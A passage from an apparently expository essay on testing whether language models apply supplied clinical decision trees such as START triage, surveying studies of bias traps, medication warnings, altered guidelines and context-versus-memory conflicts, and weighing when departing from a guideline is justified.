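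The main measure, the "bias trap rate", is the share of pairs in which the model gave the altered patient the same diagnosis as the original, counting only pairs in which it got the original patient right. The table also shows how often the model was right about the altered patient or chose a third disease, as derived from the published figures.

| Model | Original patient right | Altered patient: right | Altered patient: same diagnosis again | Altered patient: third disease |
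|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45.0% | 16% | 66% | 18% |
| Lingshu-7B | 14.9% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

Across the 17 models and agent systems tested, the trap rate ranged from 37% to 66%. Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models have stronger preconceptions and so fall into the trap more often. The breakdown in the table weakens this argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower trap rate than GPT-5 but was no better at diagnosing the altered patients, because more of its wrong answers named a third disease.

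The first stage also made the original patients ambiguous, which probably helps explain why even GPT-5 diagnosed only 54% of them correctly. Four physicians approved 96.1% of a sample of 1,500 pairs, but it is easier to approve an intended diagnosis than to reach it from the description.

The models had no guideline in their prompts, so the results show how they diagnose from what they learned in training. They also received each case separately, so an earlier answer could not have influenced a later one. When a model gave two similar patients the same diagnosis, either the familiar pattern outweighed the changed detail or the model had not learned what the detail meant.

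The researchers had GPT-5 classify the errors of three models, and people checked a subset. In about 35% of GPT-5's errors, the reasoning never mentioned the decisive detail. In 43% it mentioned the detail but gave it too little weight, and in 22% it explained the detail away. (The paper presents the last two figures as shares of the cases that mention the detail, but all three add up to 100%, which suggests they are shares of all errors.) Readers can spot an invented explanation fairly easily, but they have to know which detail mattered to notice an omission. START's template helps because it requires a quotation at every node the model reaches.

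Newer models have done better on a smaller set. A medical team wrote 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children for *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.4 diagnosed 77.4% of the original patients correctly and then failed on 25.6% of their altered counterparts. The corresponding figures were 82.0% and 25.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 54.8% and 50.4% for GLM-5.

*MamaBench* also uses the name "bias trap rate", but its formula counts every wrong diagnosis of the altered patient. By that formula, GPT-5's rate on *MedEinst* would be 71% instead of 52%. The published rates therefore understate the improvement, though the expert-written pairs may also be clearer.

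Some of these failures are ordinary mistakes. In one test, GPT-4o got only the original patient right in 61 pairs and only the altered patient right in 36. A preconception that favours the original diagnosis can't explain those 36 pairs, so it probably doesn't explain all of the 61 either.

### Settling on an answer early

*MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) used the same pairs to study what happens when a model reaches its token limit before it finishes reasoning. The model, a version of Gemma 4 31B with further medical training, could write up to 3,000 tokens before it had to answer. It gave no usable answer for 94 of the 434 patients. In 75 of those cases, the unfinished reasoning already stated a diagnosis, and when the researchers had the model finish, it gave the same diagnosis in 67.

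This shows that the final stretch of text often didn't change the diagnosis, but not that the model chose the diagnosis first. The researchers extracted the last diagnosis stated in the unfinished text, which the model could have reached after a thorough review of the evidence. Choosing a leaf early is a shortcut only if the findings considered by then don't determine which leaf is correct.

The reasoning also seems to have helped. With thinking turned off, the model got both patients right in 53.5% of pairs. With thinking turned on and a second chance to finish its answer, it got both right in 63.6%. In one case, the unfinished reasoning named juvenile arthritis, and the continuation corrected this to bone cancer.

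An older study found that models skipped much more basic steps. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested models based on Llama 2 on the records of 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal diseases. The models had to request examinations and tests before diagnosing. Guidelines for all four diseases recommend a physical examination, but WizardLM requested it for only 63.9% of patients. None of the models consistently ordered all the required kinds of laboratory tests.

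Hager and colleagues also gave the models all the information at once and changed only the order of the examination, laboratory results and scans. This shifted Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 percentage points. The order should make no difference to someone who uses all the findings, so repeating a case with its sentences in another order is an easy way to check whether a model does. These results are old and are weak evidence of how often the models of 2026 are affected by order.

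### Warnings that outlast their reason

A rule about a drug can work like a small decision tree, where a warning is given only if the patient meets a condition. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether models apply such conditions. It used 467 multiple-choice questions built from rules in sources such as the Beers Criteria, an American list of drugs that can be unsuitable for older people.

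Of these, 183 change a fact about the patient, such as age or kidney function, so that a rule starts or stops applying. Across 28 models, accuracy averaged 57.7% when the change should trigger a warning and 37.1% when it should remove one. The last column below is the share of linked pairs in which the model answered both questions correctly.

| Model | Should trigger a warning | Should remove a warning | Both right |
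|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.6% | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% |

Twenty-five models did worse at removing warnings. The three exceptions were two small medical models that did badly on both kinds of question and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested. Gemini's published percentages are consistent with 53 correct answers of each kind, out of 71 and 68 questions. Medical training did not close the gap between the two kinds of question, since MedGemma beat Gemma 3, its general-purpose relative, by about 22 points on both.

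The rules do not seem to have been in the prompt. According to Hou and colleagues, each item consisted of a patient description, a question and answer options, and the shared instructions were to give a short rationale and the chosen letters. The models had to recall each rule, so the study can't show whether they would have withdrawn the warning if the prompt had included the rule.

One printed example does look like a model overriding its own correct step. The rule is to reduce the dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL a minute. The patient is 73 and his clearance is 52. Lingshu-32B noted the 52 and correctly identified "none of the above" as the answer, but then wrote that moderate kidney impairment calls for a lower dose of tramadol, and chose tramadol.

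### Asking for the smallest change

A model can also propose the altered patient itself. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (*Beyond Accuracy*, September 2026) gave six models 150 questions from MedQA, which are in the style of licensing exams. Each model first answered a question, then had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a different, specified option correct, and answer the new version.

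The models succeeded in only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) to change a question so that a different answer became correct. For a question about how much heparin to give a 50 kg patient, MedGemma 27B succeeded by changing the weight to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In a failed attempt, GPT-4o mini had to make a different biopsy finding correct for a man with an inflamed bowel. It changed the patient's sex to female, but the answer stayed the same.

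In 57.3% of the failures, the answer did not change to the specified option, and in 26.0% the model changed too much. Accuracy on the original questions predicted success poorly. A distilled version of DeepSeek R1 answered 81.6% of them correctly but succeeded at only 10.0% of the changes, while MedGemma answered 87.1% correctly and succeeded at 63.3% of the changes.

The low success rate probably makes the models look weaker than they are. The target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and no small, realistic change may be enough to reach some options. For example, one option in the heparin question was that nobody could calculate the dose. A model could also propose a good change and then fail to respond to it, and the score would treat this the same as a bad proposal. Language models did all the judging, with no clinicians involved.

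A decision tree would remove most of these problems, because software can compute the smallest change exactly. Izza and colleagues give an efficient method. Patient C needs one changed finding to become red, while patient B needs three to become yellow. A model that proposes only a slower breathing rate for B correctly identifies where his reference path ends but does not account for the rest of the tree.

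Still, this tests whether the model can work with the tree when asked about it. The same model might use a shortcut when it assigns the tags.

### Caution, misreading and other explanations

A model that keeps a warning it should have dropped may just be cautious. A needless warning often does less harm than a missed one, and developers may well have trained models to prefer it. The overtriage in tests of START and the early endings in *CPGPrompt* may have the same explanation.

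Misreading is another possibility, and it was a serious one for the models of 2023. Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of low laboratory results as low, even with the normal range beside them. In the medication study, however, 85.6% of the wrong answers in cases where a warning should have been removed mentioned the changed fact, so few of these errors came from overlooking it. A model could still have misinterpreted the fact or recalled the wrong threshold.

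The answer format may contribute too. In the tramadol question and others like it, removing the warning means choosing "none of the above" when asked which drug needs a lower dose. A model that tends to avoid that option would show the same gap even if it weren't cautious about drugs. Researchers could check this by asking which drugs are safe at the full dose, so that removing a warning adds an option to the answer.

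Telling these explanations apart requires a series of altered patients, not just one. Suppose a researcher puts START in the prompt and varies only patient C's breathing rate, from 12 to 40.

| Explanation | Expected tags |
|---|---|
| The model follows the tree | Yellow up to 29, red from 30 |
| Caution | Red from a lower rate, such as 24, with almost no errors above 30 |
| A remembered threshold | A clean switch at the wrong rate, such as 31 |
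| Misreading | Errors in both directions that change with the wording, such as "13 breaths in half a minute" |
| A shortcut that ignores the rate | The same tag at every rate |

Caution and a low remembered threshold would look alike in this series. To tell them apart, the researcher could raise the threshold in the supplied tree to 35. A cautious model should then switch to red at a higher point than before, while a model that relies on memory should switch at the same point.

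Patient A needs a different comparison, because a red tag for him could come from caution or from an overall impression of severity. He can be compared with a calm casualty with a sprained ankle who cannot walk, chats with the rescuers and breathes 32 times a minute. START tags this second man red, although he seems well. Caution would not lower the second man's tag, so a model that tags A red and him yellow is probably basing both tags on how ill the men seem.

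## Altered guidelines as a test of what the model follows

Raising the breathing threshold in the supplied tree helps distinguish a cautious model from one that relies on memory, and changing other parts of the tree can help in the same way. Patient C cannot walk and breathes 26 times a minute, with no other bad findings, so START classes her as yellow. A model with START in its prompt can reach yellow by applying either that text or the version it learned in training, and its five lines of narration can be the same in both cases. Testing more patients doesn't help, because a model that has learned START perfectly would get them all right without using the prompt.

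To separate the two, a researcher can change the tree. Call the real tree *T* and the altered one *T*′. A patient *x* is a conflict case if *T*′(*x*) differs from *T*(*x*). For a conflict case, the answer *T*′(*x*) fits the supplied text and *T*(*x*) fits the recalled guideline. Everyone else gets the same answer from both trees and doesn't count towards the score. (In the medication study by Hou and colleagues, the patient changed and the rule stayed the same.)

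No published study appears to have altered START or any other clinical flowchart to test whether a model follows it. The nearest evidence comes from altered tasks outside medicine, contradictory national guidelines, deliberately altered trial reports and real guideline revisions.

### Five ways to alter a tree

| Alteration | Example in START | Conflict cases |
|---|---|---|
| Moved threshold | Red from 20 breaths a minute instead of 30 | Casualties like C, who breathe 20 to 29 times a minute and have no other reason for red |
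| Swapped branches | At the last question, casualties who obey commands are red and the others yellow | Everyone who reaches that question |
| Relabelled leaves | The tree has BLUE wherever START has YELLOW | Every yellow casualty |
| Reordered nodes | The breathing questions come before the walking question | People who can walk but breathe 30 or more times a minute, like patient A |
| Invented names | "Velk" replaces "breathing rate", and "tarn" replaces "red" | None, because there is no recalled answer |

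Changing a threshold is probably the best first test, because the guideline stays medically plausible and the model has to use the new number to get the answer right. Relabelling the leaves gives weaker evidence, since a model could run the START triage protocol from memory and translate the colour at the end. Swapping branches has the same problem, and it also makes the tree absurd, which may lead the model to object.

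Reordering the questions can change the path without changing any patient's colour. If the pulse question comes before the breathing rate, patient B is still red, but his reference path now ends at the pulse question because his pulse is missing. A model that gives the correct tag but narrates the old order has recited START from memory.

Ready-made vignettes are often useless for this test. One example in Hagiwara and colleagues' paper is a man with a neck injury who breathes 28 times a minute, has a capillary refill of four seconds and doesn't follow commands. Lowering the breathing threshold to 20 makes his breathing a reason for red, but his capillary refill and failure to follow commands already make him red, so the result doesn't change. The paper's synthetic cases include the findings as structured data, so software could run both trees on each case and keep only those where the results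 differ.

### Moving the breathing threshold in both directions

If the supplied tree makes casualties red at 20 or more breaths a minute, patient C, at 26, moves from yellow to red. Patient E is like C except that he breathes 34 times a minute. START makes him red, but a tree with a threshold of 40 makes him yellow, because he passes the breathing question, has a pulse and obeys commands.

One of these tests alone is not enough, because a model that overtriages will tag C red whatever the tree contains and so pass the test with the lowered threshold. The table shows the tags to expect from four kinds of model.

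| Model | C, threshold 30 | C, threshold 20 | E, threshold 30 | E, threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the supplied tree | Yellow | Red | Red | Yellow |
| Recalls START | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Always overtriages | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Becomes cautious when the tree looks odd | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |

Testing patient C with the unaltered tree identifies a model that always overtriages, but not one that recognises START and overtriages only when the tree seems wrong. That second model gets C right under both trees, so only patient E reveals it.

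Models can also lean towards undertriage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency*, a blinded comparison of three recent models on respiratory questions, Grok 4.1 gave a recommendation that wasn't urgent enough in 13.3% of its responses and one that was too urgent in 7.3%. For ChatGPT-5.5 the figures were 4.7% and 5.3%. A model that leans towards undertriage could pass the test with the raised threshold because of that bias, without following the altered guideline.

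The lowered and raised thresholds also differ in how familiar they are likely to be to a model. Textbooks often give 20 breaths a minute as the upper end of normal for an adult, so a red tag above 20 fits other things a model has learned. A threshold of 40 has no similar support. If a model follows the lowered threshold more often than the raised one, the reason could be caution or familiarity.

### Scoring four outcomes

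Each answer to a conflict case falls into one of four groups:

- **Supplied answer:** the colour that the altered tree gives.
- **Recalled answer:** the colour that real START gives.
- **Other:** any other colour, or no usable answer.
- **Objection or refusal:** the model declines to give a colour because it thinks the tree is wrong.

A model may also give a colour and add that the threshold looks unusual. The researcher then groups the response by its colour and records the remark separately. This grouping does not address whether a model should object to a harmful guideline.

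The four counts mean little without controls. One control uses the same patients with the unaltered tree. Another replaces the medical terms in the altered tree and the vignettes with invented ones: "Velk 26. Is the velk 20 or more? YES: TARN." This keeps the structure and the numbers the same but prevents the model from relying on remembered medical knowledge.

The following counts are invented. They describe three models, each tested on 100 conflict cases, half with the lowered threshold and half with the raised one.

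| Invented counts | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, unaltered START | 97 | 96 | 97 |
| Correct, altered tree in invented terms | 95 | 58 | 96 |
| Altered START: supplied answer | 60 | 57 | 94 |
| Altered START: recalled answer | 34 | 36 | 2 |
| Altered START: other | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Altered START: objection or refusal | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Model R follows the tree. P and Q both score 37 to 39 points lower on the altered tree than on the real one, but their results differ when the tree uses invented terms. P follows that unfamiliar tree 95% of the time, but only 60% when the tree resembles START, so interference from memory lowers its score by about 35 points. Q scores 58% even when memory can't interfere, so it has trouble following any tree it doesn't already know, and its 96% on real START came largely from recall.

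Nearly every answer in this test is red or yellow, so a model that guessed between them would give the recalled answer half the time. Some of Q's 36 recalled answers are therefore probably just mistakes. P's recalled answers can't mostly be mistakes, because P made only five errors in the invented version.

### Reasoning or reciting

This design comes from outside medicine. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took eleven tasks that language models did well and changed the rules. One altered task was addition in base 9, where 5 + 6 is 12 because the first digit counts nines. Others included chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and a fictional version of the programming language Python that counts from 1 instead of 0. A model that understands addition in general should be able to add in either base, while one that has memorised sums will answer 11.

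GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2 all did consistently worse under the changed rules, whether or not the prompt encouraged them to reason step by step. Some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On most tasks the models still did better than chance, so Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model. These models are long out of date, so the size of the drop is only of historical interest, but the controls are still useful.

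One is a comprehension check, an easy question that tests whether the model has understood the new rule. For base 9, the question was which number comes next. For START, it could be "At what breathing rate does this tree start tagging casualties red?" A model that answers 20 and then tags C yellow can state the threshold but did not apply it. GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did worse on the altered tasks.

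Wu and colleagues also found that, in arithmetic, a base's familiarity mattered more than its closeness to base 10. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The main objection to this test is that the altered task may be harder than the original. For example, base 11 needs an extra digit, and finding a note of a melody in a new key takes two steps if the model first recalls the usual key and then transposes. Changing the respiratory rate cutoff in START is less open to this objection, because comparing 26 with 20 is no harder than comparing it with 30. Reordering the tree is more likely to add difficulty, and the version in invented terms helps show how hard the reordered tree is to follow.

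Later work suggests two more controls. One is to check the answer the model is assumed to recall. *Task Matters* (2025) counted an answer as a model's belief only if the model gave it across several wordings of the question and rejected the alternatives. With START, a researcher would first ask the model for each patient's colour several times with no tree in the prompt, and keep only the patients to whom it consistently gives the same colour as START.

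The other control is a tree with new wording and the same meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested models that judge whether behaviour is safe under a written policy. When a strict policy was made lenient, at least 99% of the changed verdicts went in the expected direction. But the models also changed some verdicts when only the wording changed. If rewording START while keeping the threshold at 30 changes C's tag, then a change under the altered tree can't be attributed entirely to the new number.

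### How big a change, and how convincing a text

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied the size of the alteration. The researchers asked models 249 questions about drug doses and supplied a reference text in which they had multiplied the correct number by a factor between 0.1 and 10. They ran similar tests with sports records, news, dates, names and places.

One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg according to the reference text. Without the text, GPT-4o answered 20. With it, the answer depended on the number:

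| Dose in the text | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

Across the whole of *ClashEval*, models adopted a number from the text less often the further it was from their own answer. When the model's own answer was right and the text was wrong, GPT-4o followed the text 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. The lower rate is better in *ClashEval*, where the aim was to reject errors, but it would be worse in a test of whether a model follows the supplied tree.

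A result at one threshold may not hold at another. A possible reason, cited in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), is that components inside a model that promote the supplied text and components that promote memory can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. It would make sense to test START with thresholds such as 20, 25, 35, 40 and 60. A threshold of 300 would look like a typing error, so a model could reasonably ignore it.

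Researchers disagree about whether models usually rely on memory or on the text they are given. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists studies in which models relied on memory, studies in which they followed the text, and one that found both. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes much of the difference to the quality of the text. In an experiment that swapped a name in an existing passage, models answered from memory 47% of the time. When the text was a fluent passage written to support the new claim, they followed it 96% of the time.

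A START flowchart with one changed number is more like the swapped name. It is titled START, five of its six questions match the version the model learned, and it includes no explanation for the change to the sixth. A researcher could run the same altered tree under a made-up name, such as "the Halden protocol". If the model then follows the new threshold more often, the name START was prompting it to use the old one.

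Newer models can also give the supplied text too much weight. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge. The model's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible contradiction.

### The new threshold in the narration, the old one in the answer

A model can quote the altered tree correctly and still give the answer it remembers. Take patient C with the threshold at 20, where the correct tag is red. Each of these lines for the breathing rate could come before a final answer of yellow:

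| Test in the line | Answer | Next | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more? | YES | RED | The final answer contradicts the line |
| 20 or more? | NO | N5 | Reading error, since 26 is more than 20 |
| 20 or more? | YES | N5 | Branching error |
| 30 or more? | NO | N5 | The line contains START's real threshold |

Only the last line openly shows that the model used the recalled guideline. The other three cite the new threshold, so a reader skimming the narration could easily conclude that the model followed the supplied tree.

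The first line is the most revealing because it matches the reference path exactly and would get full marks on a measure of path agreement, yet the tag must have come from somewhere else. With the unaltered tree, the same model would write "30 or more? NO", continue through the pulse and commands, and finish with yellow. The lines and the tag would then agree, and nobody would have reason to suspect that they had separate origins.

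A single case like this could be a slip, but the comparison with invented terms applies here too. If the model rarely contradicts itself about velks but often does about breathing rates, and its errors tend to match START, memory of START is the likely cause.

### National guidelines that disagree

The closest medical equivalent of this test uses real guidelines. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, wrote 30 vignettes about brain and spine imaging where the advice in an American guideline differs from that in one from another country or from Europe. For a suspected stroke, for example, American protocols favour a quick CT scan and French ones an early MRI.

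When the prompt named no guideline, o3, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large each gave the American advice in 27 of 30 cases, and still did so in 24 to 26 cases when the vignettes were in French. The researchers then named the guideline to follow and, in a further test, attached it as a PDF. The table shows how often the models followed the requested guideline.

| Model | American, named | American, PDF | Other, named | Other, web search | Other, PDF |
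|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.7% | 100% | 36.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.7% | 93.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Large | 80.0% | 93.3% | 30.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |

Supplying the text of a non-American guideline mostly worked, but only naming the guideline was mostly useless. This is good evidence that a supplied guideline can overcome a strong preference from training. It is also a reason not to rely on a prompt like "use START" if the hospital has its own version.

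Some of the preference may have remained even with the PDF attached. The three models together failed on 13 of 90 answers for the other guidelines and 4 of 90 for the American ones. This is only weak evidence, because no model's gap was statistically significant on its own and all three answered the same 30 vignettes. According to the abstract, the PDFs brought every model above 90%, but the overall figures in the results section are 90.0% for DeepSeek and 86.7% for Mistral.

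Unlike an altered tree, the study's non-American guidelines are real, so the models may have learned them too. Bazerbachi and colleagues ran the PDF tests on the companies' public websites and the other tests, apart from web search, through a programming interface, so the tests may have differed in more than the attachment. They don't report how often the models gave the American answer when they failed with a PDF. The models only had to recommend a scan, so there was no path to check.

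### MedCounterFact

The largest test with deliberately altered medical text is MedCounterFact, which changes evidence from clinical trials (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026, *Faithfulness vs. Safety*). Each of its 203 questions asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and comes with reports of about two trials on average. The correct answers come from expert reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research.

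The researchers had GPT-5-mini replace the treatment throughout the question and the reports with one of four things:

- a nonsense word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment for something else, such as penicillin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

Everything else stayed the same, including the results. GPT-5-mini refused to write three of the poison versions, which left 809 altered versions.

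Nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, answered questions in a multiple-choice version, which included "uncertain" as an option, and a free-response version. When the prompt contained the altered reports, the models mostly gave the answer those reports supported, about as often as they did with the original treatment. Casting the model as an experienced clinician made no difference. Telling it to question whether the evidence was plausible helped a little, but even then no model's rate of choosing "uncertain" was more than 13 percentage points higher for altered treatments than for real ones. A check of 1,600 answers found no refusals.

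The written reasoning was rarely more critical. One response questioned an HIV trial because cocaine would not be part of such a treatment. Another suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, absorbable material. A third set out a comparison of "the ladder arm" with standard care and continued. For the poisons, up to 80% of responses did not indicate that anything was wrong.

Mo and colleagues also trained a probe on the internal activations of one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to tell household objects from treatments. When the model was given a report altered to describe a trial of a toaster, the probe classed "toaster" as a treatment after about six mentions. It didn't do so when the word was scattered through unrelated trial sentences. This result covers one word in one model, but it is consistent with the supplied text displacing what the model had learned about toasters.

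The results suggest that models give supplied medical text a lot of weight and rarely object to it. The results are weaker evidence about altered flowcharts, because MedCounterFact contains no conflict cases in the sense used here. Replacing the drug's name did not change the trial's results, so the correct answer stayed the same. A model that recognised the trial from its other details and remembered the real conclusion would get the same score as one that accepted the substitute, such as a bowling ball, as the treatment.

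When asked to compare mustard gas with a short course of two HIV drugs, without any trial reports, GPT-5-mini replied that the risk was lower with zidovudine, a real HIV drug, and never mentioned the gas. It seems to have recalled the treatment that mustard gas had replaced. Recall can't explain the main result, since adding the altered reports clearly changed the answers, but it makes it hard to tell what share of the answers was due to the supplied text.

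The conflict is also of a different kind. Few models can have learned that ladders do nothing to treat HIV patients, so what they remember conflicts with the question as a whole but doesn't supply a different answer. Memory of START does supply one, including a number. Five of the nine models also have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

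A low rate of objections may also mean that a model didn't notice the change. Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, showed 21 models a real guideline excerpt next to an altered one and asked which was more trustworthy. The models chose the altered one 40.6% of the time. They did so in 54.2% of cases with a wrong dose, 49.9% with the wrong group of patients and 44.2% with inverted advice. (The evaluations for the separate types add up to 12,002, although the study had only 10,500, so these three figures are uncertain.)

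Much of this was due to position. The models picked the first excerpt 72.7% of the time, so their accuracy was 82.3% when the real one came first and 36.7% when it came second. In two thirds of the wrong choices, the model's explanation described the excerpts as equivalent. Omar and colleagues tested whether models can spot an alteration, which is a different skill from following one. In a START test, the comprehension check would help show whether a model that didn't object had registered the new number.

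### Real revisions to guidelines

Real guidelines also change, and a model may have learned the old version. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 such revisions, 116 of them changes to a threshold. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. GPT-5 judged whether each answer identified the change, was clinically correct, and included everything the revision required.

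| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

The gap between the first and last columns resembles the narration that cites the new threshold without using it. For Qwen3 4B, though, the more common problem seems to have been leaving out part of the recommendation, such as a condition on who should get the treatment. In the paper's figures, about 41% of the model's answers fell short of full inclusion, but only 5.9% of all its answers kept outdated content. Longer recommendations were also harder to include in full.

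Even the 5.9% can't be attributed to memory, because the old recommendation was in the prompt and the model may have copied it from there. Since these are published revisions, a recent model may also have learned the new version, in which case its memory would agree with the supplied text.

Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3 4B to prioritize the new evidence. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, while full inclusion barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%. An instruction like "use this tree even if you know a different version", from the START prompt above, may therefore reduce interference from old guidance without helping the model apply new guidance.

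Two clinicians checked 300 of the answers and found full inclusion in 52.0%, compared with 57.3% when GPT-5 graded them. They judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically wrong. In the others, the omission didn't make the advice incorrect. An answer to an altered START can't be incomplete but correct, because it is a single colour. "Clinically correct" is therefore the closer comparison with START, and more than 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers met that standard.

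### What a pass leaves unproved

Suppose a model tags C red when the threshold is 20 and E yellow when it is 40, and does this reliably across hundreds of similar patients. Its answers depend on the number in the supplied tree, but may not depend on much else in it. The model could be applying START from memory for the other five questions and using the supplied tree only for the changed number. To find out whether it follows the rest of the tree, the researcher would have to alter each question in turn, and then several at once.

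Passing this test also doesn't show whether the model follows the prompt when the prompt agrees with its memory. Given the real START, the model can answer correctly from memory, and it may well do so. That becomes a problem when a hospital's version differs from the standard one at a step nobody thought to test.

Patient A can also help test whether the model follows the order of the questions. If the supplied tree has the lowered threshold but still begins with walking, he should stay green at 34 breaths a minute, but a model that applies the changed threshold first might tag him red.

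A pass also doesn't show that the written lines affected the answer. To test this, a researcher can leave the altered tree's threshold at 20, replace C's breathing line with "26 a minute, 20 or more? NO, next N5", and let the model continue. If it answers red without correcting the line, it has followed the supplied tree, not the written line.

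## When leaving the guideline is justified

The tests with altered trees rightly count an answer from memory as a failure, because they measure whether a model follows the text in its prompt. That standard isn't obviously right for a model that helps with real patients. A model that tags patient A red doesn't follow the tree, but a doctor who saw a man with chest pain who was breathing 34 times a minute might also tag him red.

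### What the strict view assumes

Treating every departure from the supplied tree as a failure assumes that the tree covers the patient and is correct and current, and that the user wants the model to follow it without judging it.

A tree can produce an outcome for a patient it was not written for. START is for adults, but none of its six questions is about age. A healthy six-month-old cannot walk and may well breathe 34 times a minute, so following the tree in the START prompt would mean tagging her red. Reaching a leaf therefore does not prove that the tree applies. In the ChatGPT study by Franc and colleagues, the specialists applied standard START to all 391 vignettes, although 109 described patients aged 16 or younger. A prompt can address this by allowing the answer "not covered", as MEGA-CDP's does.

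START has a poor record of accuracy. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* reports that it correctly identified none of the patients who belonged in yellow in Bhalla and colleagues' 100 trauma charts. START is also only one of several imperfect trees that someone could supply. A meta-analysis of trauma registers, *Accuracy of prehospital triage systems for mass casualty incidents* (2022), found signs that another tree, Triage Sieve, is less accurate than START.

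But a tree's errors justify a departure only if the model does better in the cases where it departs. Suppose 5 of 100 walking casualties urgently need treatment, and a model moves 20 of the 100 to red because they look ill, including 4 of those 5. The model has found 4 people START would have missed, but it has also put 16 others ahead of casualties who may need help more. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many red casualties the rescuers can treat.

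Whether leaving the guideline is justified depends most on who the user is assumed to be. A researcher measuring path agreement or an instructor preparing an answer key wants *T*(*x*), even for the infant. Giving them another colour, however sensible, would misreport what the tree prescribes. A paramedic with a casualty in front of her probably wants something else. The START prompt's instruction to ignore findings the tree does not ask about settles how to choose the tag, but she might still want to hear about the chest pain.

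### The case against exceptions

The best argument for the strict view is that triage rules exist to make decisions uniform under pressure. *METASTART* (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of how accurately people apply START, describes rescuers having to make morally difficult decisions in unfamiliar conditions with very little information. A simple flowchart gives physicians, nurses, trainees and ambulance crews the same way to make these decisions.

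Applying the guideline uniformly is useful because the person who allocates ambulances never sees most of the casualties and has to rely on red meaning the same thing from every rescuer. A rescuer who moves patient A to red can see that he benefits, but not who waits longer as a result. Exceptions also favour patients whose problems are easy to notice. Patient A can complain of chest pain, while someone bleeding internally may be sitting quietly nearby.

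Private exceptions also make the rule harder to improve. If rescuers give walking casualties who look ill a higher priority without saying so, START will look better in the records than it is, and nobody will learn that the walking question needs changing.

Every triage tree trades missed casualties against false alarms. In *The implication of a translational triage tool in mass casualty incidents*, participants from several countries triaged five patient cards with their usual system and then with a newer tool. Among those who normally used START, sensitivity (the share of true cases identified) rose from about 92% to 99% with the new tool, while specificity (the share of non-cases correctly ruled out) fell from 77% to 66%. A tree's designers can choose such a trade-off openly and apply it to every user, but users who make private exceptions change it by an unknown amount.

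All of this applies to language models, perhaps with more force. One model could triage every casualty at a disaster, so a bad exception would affect all of them. Its exceptions might also be inconsistent, since GPT-4 in 2023 gave the same triage colour in all ten repetitions only about half the time.

I find no good answer to this as an argument against exceptions that nobody else knows about.

This argument is much weaker against changing the tree for everyone, for instance by tagging elderly patients who can walk yellow, or against reassessing patients once everyone has a tag. Patient A can be tagged green for now and still be the first green casualty a clinician reassesses.

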